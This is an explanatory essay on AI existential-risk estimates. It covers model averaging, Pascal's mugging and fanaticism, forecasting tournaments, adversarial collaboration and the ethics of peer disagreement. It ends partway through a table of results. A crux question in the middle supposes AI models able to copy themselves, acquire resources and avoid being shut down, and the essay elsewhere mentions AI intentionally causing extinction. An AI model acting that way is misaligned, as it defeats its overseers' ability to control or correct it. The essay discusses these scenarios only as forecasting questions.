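Even when the average is right, it doesn't show how much the estimate should change with new evidence. Suppose one coin is known to be fair and another has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. The probability of heads on the first toss is 50% for both. After three heads in a row, it is still 50% for the fair coin but 80% for the other. Similarly, if Harriet learned that the unstoppable-AI model was false, her p(doom) would drop from 5.7% to about 0.7%, while someone who got 5.7% from a single model would have no reason to change their estimate.

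Owen Cotton-Barratt therefore suggests that the newspaper's headline should instead be that an expert sees a 1% chance that we live in a high-risk world. Readers would then see that we should first find out whether we live in that world. This is good advice when there is time to investigate, but it doesn't help with the five-minute decision, where the cosmologist has to act on the weights he has.

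### Where the weights can come from

Averaging over models can show that a small chance of being wrong matters, but the reliability of the result depends on the weights given to each model. Ord and colleagues base theirs partly on the record of similar arguments, such as how often papers turn out to contain serious errors. That works less well for AI, because nobody has such a record for arguments about superintelligence. Independent reviewers can still look for mistakes, and Ord and colleagues suggest that one team attempt an objective assessment while another tries to show that the danger is real.

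People can also change their weights as events favor one model over another. Suppose Harriet decides that AI progress since 2024 was ten times less likely on the skeptical model than on the other two. She should divide that model's 25% weight by ten and rescale all three weights to add up to 100%. The skeptical model's weight falls to about 3%, but her p(doom) rises only from 5.7% to 7.4%. She can't learn from rapid progress whether AI is unstoppable or manageable if both of those models predicted it.

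She would learn more from evidence about whether people can control AI. Suppose that early accidents led to effective limits on AI, and that this was five times as likely under the cautious model as under either of the others. Starting again from 5.7%, her estimate would fall to about 2.2%.

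## When is working on AI risk a case of Pascal's mugging?

Someone like Harriet, with a p(doom) of several percent, may still have only a tiny chance of changing what happens. If she gives money to AI safety anyway because so many lives are at stake, a critic may say she has fallen for Pascal's mugging. Pascal's mugging is an argument for making a real sacrifice in return for a tiny chance of an enormous but finite benefit.

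### The mugger's offer

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) introduced the name. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of powers of three about 7.6 trillion levels high. 3^^^^3 is far larger. A common rule makes simpler hypotheses more probable, and 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to describe, so under that rule the threat is nowhere near as improbable as the number is large. Yudkowsky would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he worried that an AI following the rule strictly would let such threats dominate its decisions.

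Bostrom (2009) turned the case into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises magic in return. The wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal, who puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected gain is 100 happy days, against the loss of one.

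In Pascal's Wager the reward is infinite, so any probability above zero is enough to justify the wager. The mugger insists that his powers are "strictly finite", which avoids the problems with infinite values but makes the size of the probability matter. If Pascal had put the probability at one in 10 quintillion, the same offer would have been worth only a tenth of a day, but the mugger could then have promised a hundred times as much.

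Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less believable. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023), he gives a promise of x happy days a probability of 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), which keeps the expected reward below a millionth of a day however large x is. The mugger then introduces his boss, who has 2^x other muggers silently promising the same thing, and the expected reward grows without limit again. Pascal can switch to a formula that falls faster, but his only reason to choose it is that it lets him keep his wallet.

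Hiller and Hasan prefer a "many muggers" reply, modeled on the many gods objection to Pascal's Wager. For all Pascal knows, some other stranger with magic powers would reward him just as richly for refusing to pay. If the two possibilities are equally likely, they cancel out. The reply fails if paying is more likely to bring the reward than refusing is, so it wouldn't defeat a case for AI safety work that had some evidence behind it.

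### Fifty thousand trades

Dismissing the mugger's offer because the odds are too long has consequences that are hard to accept. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) illustrates this with a dying woman who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

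| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like an improvement, but a woman who accepts them all ends up exchanging a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and other philosophers call it fanaticism. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* gives a moral version, in which a donor lets one person die for a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people.

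The woman could instead refuse at some point, however many years the devil adds. This is timidity, and the natural explanation for it is that extra years eventually add almost no value. Suppose ten billion happy years are already close to the best possible. She should then prefer a coin toss between ten billion happy years and one hour of misery to a coin toss between 10⁸⁰ happy years and two hours of misery. More strangely, if the value of helping people also has a limit, ending extreme poverty could be nearly worthless if enough good things had already happened in other galaxies.

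Her last option is to give up transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must also prefer tea to water. She could then prefer each ticket to the one before it and still prefer the first to the last. But she would pay a little for every trade and pay again to get her first ticket back, so she would end up with the ticket she started with and less money.

Kosonen considers the debate unresolved. The principles that support fanaticism are individually plausible, but some of them contradict each other in games with infinite expected value. In such games, a fanatic may also pay to keep something she could have kept for free.

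### Ignoring small probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, accepts a form of timidity and proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the payoff. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested the same in 1714, so the rule is called Nicolausian discounting. With a threshold of one in a million, Pascal keeps his wallet. But if the dying woman stops trading just before her chance of survival falls below that threshold, she will have accepted about 13,800 trades and will still almost certainly die.

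The verdict also depends on how we group outcomes. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and we list 100,000 equally likely ways it could happen. Each has a probability of one in ten million, so under the rule we would ignore them all. If we listed the catastrophe as a single outcome, we would take it seriously. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that theories that ignore improbable states can't avoid this dependence.

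Beckstead and Thomas describe a fix called tail discounting. It orders outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at each end, up to a total probability equal to the threshold, except to break ties. Splitting outcomes more finely no longer changes the verdict, but tiny differences in probability now matter far too much. A chance of helping one person that is just above the threshold counts for at least as much as a chance of helping 10⁸⁰ people that is just below it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences.

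*Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends discounting small probabilities with more repairs: combining similar outcomes before applying the threshold, adding up repeated small changes, and phasing in the discount gradually. The essay acknowledges that these repairs fail for a gamble with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times larger than the last. Every prize is too improbable to count and too different from its neighbors to combine with them.

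### Risks of one in a million

People act on quite small probabilities without seeming fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill point out in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that wearing a helmet or a seat belt is still sensible. Airlines train pilots for jet engine failure, even though it happens roughly once in 400,000 flight hours and hardly ever causes a crash. Astronomers track large asteroids, although the chance of a planet-wide disaster from one is between one in a million and one in ten million per century.

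*Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that wearing a seat belt requires almost no sacrifice, whereas a fanatic makes large sacrifices. It adds that the risk depends on whether we consider a single trip or a lifetime of driving. A seat belt lowers the risk of death on a one-mile trip by only about one in a billion, but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, so it makes more sense to judge the habit of wearing one than its use on a single trip. Both points weaken the seat-belt comparison, but pilot training and asteroid surveys are harder to dismiss because they are expensive.

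They also rest on evidence. Engineers count engine failures and astronomers count asteroids, while Pascal made up his probability of one in 10 quadrillion and could have been wrong by many orders of magnitude. With good evidence, even longer odds can be worth acting on. In an election with 100 million voters, one vote may have between a one in 100 million and a one in 10 million chance of deciding the result, but the better government would benefit the whole country. Probabilities above one in a million are therefore not Pascalian, and smaller ones may be.

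### The chance of making a difference

People sometimes answer the charge of mugging by saying that the risk from AI is far from tiny. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

A story in an argument from April 2026 illustrates why this answer isn't enough. At the end of time, God will toss a coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is a one in a bajillion chance that he is telling the truth. He replies that the coin will settle the fate of ten bajillion people, and that this can't be a mugging because the probability of hell is 50%. It is still a mugging, because he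 offers only a one in a bajillion chance of changing the result.

If p₀ is the probability of catastrophe when a person does nothing and p₁ is the probability when she acts, her decision depends on p₀ − p₁, the amount by which she reduces the risk. That reduction can't exceed p₀, so it must be small when p₀ is low, but a high p₀ doesn't mean she can make a large one.

One reader objected that the stranger in the story either helps or does nothing, while people trying to make AI safe could make catastrophe more likely. Many people in the field believe that some of its respected projects do so, though they disagree about which ones. Suppose a project has a three in a million chance of averting doom and a two in a million chance of causing it. The net benefit is one in a million, but if either figure could be wrong by a factor of two, nobody can be sure that the project helps. Greaves and MacAskill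 think it would be too pessimistic to assume that AI safety research is as likely to backfire as to succeed. Their view is reasonable for the field as a whole, but less reassuring about any particular project.

The April argument's optimistic conclusion rests on the claim that everyone is at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. But if that is true of everyone, it gives nobody an unusually large share of the influence.

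### One contributor's share

Gowers calculated that if mathematicians as a group cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. If 1,000 people achieved this together and deserved equal credit, each would have lowered the risk by one in a million and saved about 8,000 lives in expectation. With 10,000 people, each share would be one in ten million, or 800 lives. With a million people, it would be one in a billion, or eight lives.

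*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. If the same reduction were divided equally among them, each worker's share would be about one in 1.1 million. Whether the field will achieve that much is a guess, and one more person might add far more or far less than the average share. Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields medalist who recruited Gowers to his new institute, admits that a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than mathematicians could, especially in the short term.

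One test of whether a share is too small is whether the case for acting still works without an astronomical payoff. Suppose a woman could save 250 lives by giving $1 million over her career to a charity that saves a life for every $4,000 it spends on malaria nets. If only the eight billion people alive today count, a career in AI safety would do as much good in expectation if it lowered the risk by 250 divided by eight billion, or 1 in 32 million. That would be her share if 32,000 people split the 0.1-point cut equally. With a smaller share, she would have to count future generations to prefer AI safety, and her argument would begin to resemble the mugger's.

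Small donors reach that point sooner. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of careful spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. A $10,000 donation's proportional share of that chance is one in ten billion. (Their paper uses $10 billion at this step, which would make the share one in 100 billion.) In expectation, the donation saves 0.8 lives among people alive today, compared with 2.5 if spent on malaria nets. If the future holds 10²⁴ people, it saves 100 trillion lives in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill concede that the charge of fanaticism is harder to answer for individuals than for society, although the real chance could be much higher than their lower bound.

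A strict threshold doesn't handle this case well either. If 100,000 donors each had $10,000, they could all agree that a 1 in 100,000 chance was worth $1 billion, and then each refuse to contribute because their own share of that chance, 1 in 10 billion, was too small to count. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* therefore argues that donors should judge their gifts as part of humanity's whole effort. A reader pointed out in reply that a driver can commit herself to wearing a seat belt for life but has little influence over what everyone else does about AI. A donor therefore has good reason to find out what the others will do, since her money may achieve much less if the project is never fully funded.

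### Which estimates are Pascalian?

A few people think the risk is so low that even large public programs to reduce it would count as Pascal's mugging. In a comment on Matthew's *AI might kill everyone*, a reader guessed that the chance of human extinction over the next ten years is about one in ten million. The table compares this with two much higher estimates, assuming that a policy removes a tenth of the risk and 10,000 people share the credit equally.

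| Estimate of the risk | Reduction from the policy | One person's share |
|---|---|---|
| Irving: about 50% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200,000 |
| LEAP's median expert: 2% by 2050 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5 million |
| The forum reader: 1 in 10 million over ten years | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 trillion |

A government that accepts either of the higher estimates isn't facing a Pascal's mugging when it considers such a policy. Neither is one that accepts 0.01%, because the policy would still lower the risk by 1 in 100,000. On the forum reader's estimate, the policy would save, in expectation, about 80 of the people alive today. Based on what it costs to save a life with malaria nets, that could justify spending about $320,000, but anyone who wanted to spend billions would have to appeal to the number of people who could live in the future.

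Whether an individual's work on AI risk is a case of Pascal's mugging depends more on what that person can do than on which of the higher estimates of p(doom) they accept. A full-time contributor with a 1 in 5 million chance of preventing catastrophe saves 1,600 lives in expectation, without counting anyone unborn. She can defend her choice if she has good evidence that her work helps. A small donor with a 1 in 10 billion chance usually has to count future generations to justify the donation. Nick Bostrom has argued that even cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be enormously valuable, because the future could hold 10⁵² lives. That argument is Pascalian even if p(doom) is 50%, and nobody could tell whether an act with so small an effect made catastrophe more or less likely.

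## Does debate between forecasters close the gap?

Since we can't tell from the stakes which estimate is right, an obvious next step is to have people who disagree explain their reasoning to one another. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice with AI risk, first in a large tournament and then in a small group that spent two months looking for the source of their disagreement.

### The tournament of 2022

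The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, 169 superforecasters and experts on various global risks took part. (Her post counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the two numbers are probably the wrong way round.)

Participants went through four stages, in which they made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and revised both in teams. They could win prizes for persuasive reasoning. The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for deadlines after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other participants will forecast. These were the final medians:

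| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that hardly any participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The experts and superforecasters were closest on the most distant deadline, 2100, for which the experts' median probability of extinction was eight times the superforecasters'. For 2030, it was 200 times as high.

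Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply, or to change the world as much, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%.

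Some participants blamed the format. One doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated questions and had wanted to set up calls. Another often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI extinction before, and that a few months of discussion, split with dozens of other questions, wasn't enough to absorb them.

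### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and much more discussion. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

The researchers chose participants with very different views of the risk. The eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the researchers expected them to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. Existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the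 population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarize each other's views, then look for questions that might bring them closer.

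The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were taking AI risk more seriously. At the end, the highest estimate among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

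The strict definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the gap either. Killing the last people in remote places might be much harder than killing most of humanity, so the researchers also asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100. The skeptics' median estimate was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: that the two sides hadn't understood each other, that they expected different things by 2030, that they expected different things in the longer run, and that they saw the world differently in ways that went beyond AI.

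### Did they understand each other?

At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on both sides. The skeptics wrote that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned participants gave much the same list when they described the skeptics' case. The skeptics also correctly described the concerned participants' worries that alignment is a hard technical problem, that progress has been very fast, and that competition could make developers careless.

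Rosenberg and colleagues therefore think misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause. But as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out, the skeptics did leave out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that survival would require many things to go right. Each side thought the other's outcome needed a long series of things to happen. Dung compared these two starting points, ways to survive and ways to be destroyed.

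### What a crux can and can't do

The two sides might also disagree about 2100 because they expect different things by 2030. To test this, the participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate. They turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and studied four in more depth.

The researchers scored each question by its value of information, which is high if the answer is uncertain and would change a person's estimate a lot. Suppose a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, her estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 25%, because if she expected the answer to lower her estimate on average, she should have lowered it already.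 A question about this event would be about as informative as the best question for a typical concerned participant, yet by their measure it is only about 5% as informative as learning whether AI will cause the catastrophe.

Another score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer learning the answer to a question would bring two people's forecasts. The highest-scoring question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. METR is an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The table shows the answers of the pair with the median score, under the aliases the researchers gave them.

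| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of existential catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Probability that testers find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Probability of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Probability of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers use a compromise between 15% and 31.5%, about 22.2%, as the chance that testers find the abilities. The expected gap is then

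0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

which is one point smaller than before. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.5 points and a reduction of 5.35%, probably because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.)

The reduction is small because it comes entirely from Blake and Yael's different views about what testers will find. Yael expects the possible good and bad news to balance out, leaving the gap unchanged on average. Blake thinks the bad news is less likely and expects the gap to shrink by about 1.8 points, and the compromise falls between these two estimates.

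Blake and Yael also wouldn't converge on a middle estimate. If testers found the abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. It would shrink only if testers found nothing alarming. The median skeptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but gave testers only a 1% chance of finding the abilities. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of moving to 1%, because that would already imply an estimate above 0.1%.

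The answers to some questions would probably push the sides further apart. One question asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6% if they did and rise to about 32% if they didn't, which both sides thought more likely. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change their estimates in either case.

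Several popular topics turned out to matter very little to the disagreement, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year, whether the government would require testing before AI systems are released, and whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median skeptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving such problems by then, twice the concerned group's figure. But the groups would remain far apart either way. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe would be 20% if AI solved them and about 24% if it didn't, while the skeptics' would be 0.12% and 0.10% respectively.

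Nearly all of these questions have deadlines in 2030. A finding of dangerous abilities could settle the METR question before then. Blake and Yael would move closer together if there were no such finding, but that can't be known until the deadline.

### Drawing better questions from experts

The participants may have missed the best questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way to find them. An interviewer asks an expert for her probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100, then for an event with at least a 10% chance of happening that would substantially change that probability. She can then suppose that this event has happened and name another that would matter, so her answers form a tree.

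Interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters, nearly all of them official superforecasters, then assessed the questions. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of them with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

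The most informative question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffectual response. It was 6.3% as informative as knowing whether AI would cause extinction. A question about AI taking away people's rights by 2030, for example by preventing 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, was 3.6% as informative. The figure for the best of the popular questions was 0.28%.

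The method finds better questions, but those scores came from eight people who were relatively skeptical about AI risk. A question that would teach them a lot might not bring them closer to the experts, who cared more about whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI. Similarly, among the 2023 participants, the skeptics learned most from questions about lethal technology and harmful behavior by AI, while the concerned group learned most from questions about alignment.

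### The next thousand years

Rosenberg and colleagues found much more agreement when they asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The skeptics and the concerned group gave similar probabilities that AI would cause severe harm within a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group.

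| Severe harm from AI | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The median for each period can come from a different person, so the periods don't add up to the total.)

The two groups differ mainly in when they expect the danger. Participants estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens. The median answer was 2450 among skeptics and 2045 among concerned participants, and three skeptics said never. Skeptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would take longer to develop than cognitive skills, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

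The agreement over a thousand years shows that the skeptics don't regard AI as harmless, but it covers outcomes much milder than extinction. The concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the skeptics' was 0.02%. Someone who expects the danger in 2300 also has much less reason to support emergency measures now than someone who expects it in 2040.

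### Facts, forecasts and values

People might also disagree about AI risk because they care about different things. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested this in *Why They Disagree* by using language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The models broke each argument into stated and unstated premises about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. The study then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find the premises that conflicted.

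| Type of premise | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of underlying disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose p(doom) estimates are near opposite ends of the range, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether a world with many good AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure. Koçak and colleagues studied only what guests said on one podcast, and the guests' private reasons may differ. But the results are consistent with those of the 2023 collaboration, where the disputes were also mostly about how AI would develop and what it would do.

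This should make agreement easier in principle, because evidence can settle a disagreement about forecasts but not one about values. However, evidence about catastrophe is scarce. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Queensland survey of 272 experts, who answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, so after each of the first two rounds participants saw the others' answers and anonymous reasons and could revise their own.

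By the end, the experts largely agreed about who was most vulnerable to AI risks and who was most responsible for addressing them, but they still differed sharply over the probability of catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI. Saeri and colleagues write that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements. They suggest that adversarial collaboration might do better, though the 2023 results give little reason to expect that it would.

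### Why the gap persists

The fourth explanation that Rosenberg and colleagues considered was a difference in outlook. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both groups were relying on history but chose different reference classes, although people sometimes describe the dispute as one between base rates (how often similar things have happened) and theory. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species went extinct once humans arrived.

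It is hard to reconcile such different starting points through debate. To go from 0.12% to 20%, a skeptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and few arguments are that strong. In the tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks, which is some evidence that forecasters' outlooks differ on more than AI.

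Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the institute's summary objected that this might be special pleading, unless the same people also trusted such arguments on other subjects. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can point to the record. That explains well why the concerned side argues at greater length, but it doesn't make long arguments more reliable. The podcast study suggests that the difference in length is small, since pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47.

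Much of the gap comes from how participants were chosen. The 2023 researchers picked people because they disagreed, so their results don't show how far apart typical experts and forecasters are. In the tournament, about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In 2026, LEAP's median expert put the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, compared with 12% for the tournament's AI experts, although the surveys' different dates could also explain some of the difference. But selection doesn't explain why participants barely changed their estimates after weeks of discussion, unless people with the firmest opinions were also the most likely to be chosen.

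Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As support, the researchers report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. The overestimates are good evidence of bias, but the extreme forecasts are weaker evidence, because two sound theories can agree about the next few years and still differ enormously about 2100.

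Social influence may also keep the groups apart. Of all the questions due by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether its own peers (superforecasters for the skeptics, alignment researchers for the concerned) would change their minds. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would treat a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of important new evidence. That is reasonable, but the disagreement could remain in 2030 if each group waits for its own experts to change their minds first.

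## Whose estimate deserves more weight?

Two people who still disagree after a debate must each decide how much weight to give the other's opinion. Suppose a woman who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1% meets a man who has studied the same evidence and puts it at 50%. Philosophers disagree about whether she should change her estimate just because she has learned his.

### Splitting the difference

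On the equal-weight view, she should take his opinion as seriously as her own if he is her epistemic peer, someone as likely as she is to judge the question correctly. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (Weatherson 2013) describes this as the view that people should move halfway to a peer's credence. She and the man would then both be at 25.5%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the view with an example from David Christensen. Five people split a restaurant bill, and two of them work out the shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past and neither is unusually tired or drunk, each should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

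Defenders of the view also point out that people who regularly favored their own judgment could conclude, without checking any results, that they had probably been right more often than their peers. Suppose two friends seem equally good at judging close horse races and disagree about the winner of 20 of them. If one could be 70% sure that she was right each time, she could conclude that there was about a 95% chance that she had been right more often than her friend.

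On the steadfast view, the woman at 1% and the man at 50% can both reasonably keep their estimates. Peter van Inwagen defends this view by suggesting that a person may have an insight she can't communicate. Richard Feldman replies that the other person may have one too, so she needs a reason to think hers is better. An engineer who has tested an unreleased AI model has such a reason when she argues with someone who has only read about it, but a person with a strong hunch doesn't.

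She could also compromise by giving his estimate a tenth of the weight, which would take her to 5.9%. If he did the same with hers, he would fall to 45.1%. Both would move by 4.9 points, but her estimate would become almost six times as large, while his would fall by only about a tenth. (Other ways of combining probabilities would move her much less.)

The equal-weight view can give the same answer if she has other peers. If she and eight of them say 1% and only the man says 50%, the average is also 5.9%. She probably knew before they met that informed people give estimates as high as his, so meeting one shouldn't change her estimate much.

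Weatherson describes a stranger problem for the equal-weight view, which arises because not everyone believes it. If competent philosophers reject the view, someone who follows it has to become less confident in it. This makes the view hard to hold with much conviction, though it doesn't show that the view is false.

### Who counts as a peer?

A peer is easiest to identify when there is a record of past disagreements. The encyclopedia describes two students, Janice and Danny, who often get different answers to the same math problem. In those cases, each has been right 40% of the time, and both have been wrong the other 20%. When they disagree again, Danny has no reason to favor his own answer.

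People with different p(doom) estimates have no such record on extinction. Many of them may also respect each other's judgment in general but not on this question. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who thinks a friend is as good as he is at judging whether the planet is warming. But he is so sure it is warming that if she denied it, he would be 95% confident that she was wrong.

The equal-weight view restricts such reasoning by requiring that reasons for discounting a peer be independent of the disagreement. The woman who says 1% can't argue that the man must be a poor judge because he says 50%, but she can point out that he hasn't read the relevant research, if that is true.

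This rule is hard to apply to AI risk because the dispute is partly about how to reason. In the 2023 collaboration between skeptics and concerned participants, the concerned group put more trust in long theoretical arguments. A skeptic who may count that against them can dismiss nearly everyone who disagrees with her, but one who may not has to ignore something that could make them less reliable. *Epistemic Peerhood and the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2024) warns that judging who is a peer by their related beliefs can lead to dogmatism.

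Often neither person has good reason to think their own judgment is better. The encyclopedia suggests that they should then respond much as peers would. It compares them to two people who almost certainly differ in weight, although nobody can tell which is heavier. If so, the woman can't keep her estimate of 1% merely because nobody has shown that the man is her equal.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help a novice identify an expert: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of bias, and track records. Arguments haven't settled the dispute about AI risk, other experts are divided, and both sides include people with excellent credentials, which leaves signs of bias and track records.

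### The record so far

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
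| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

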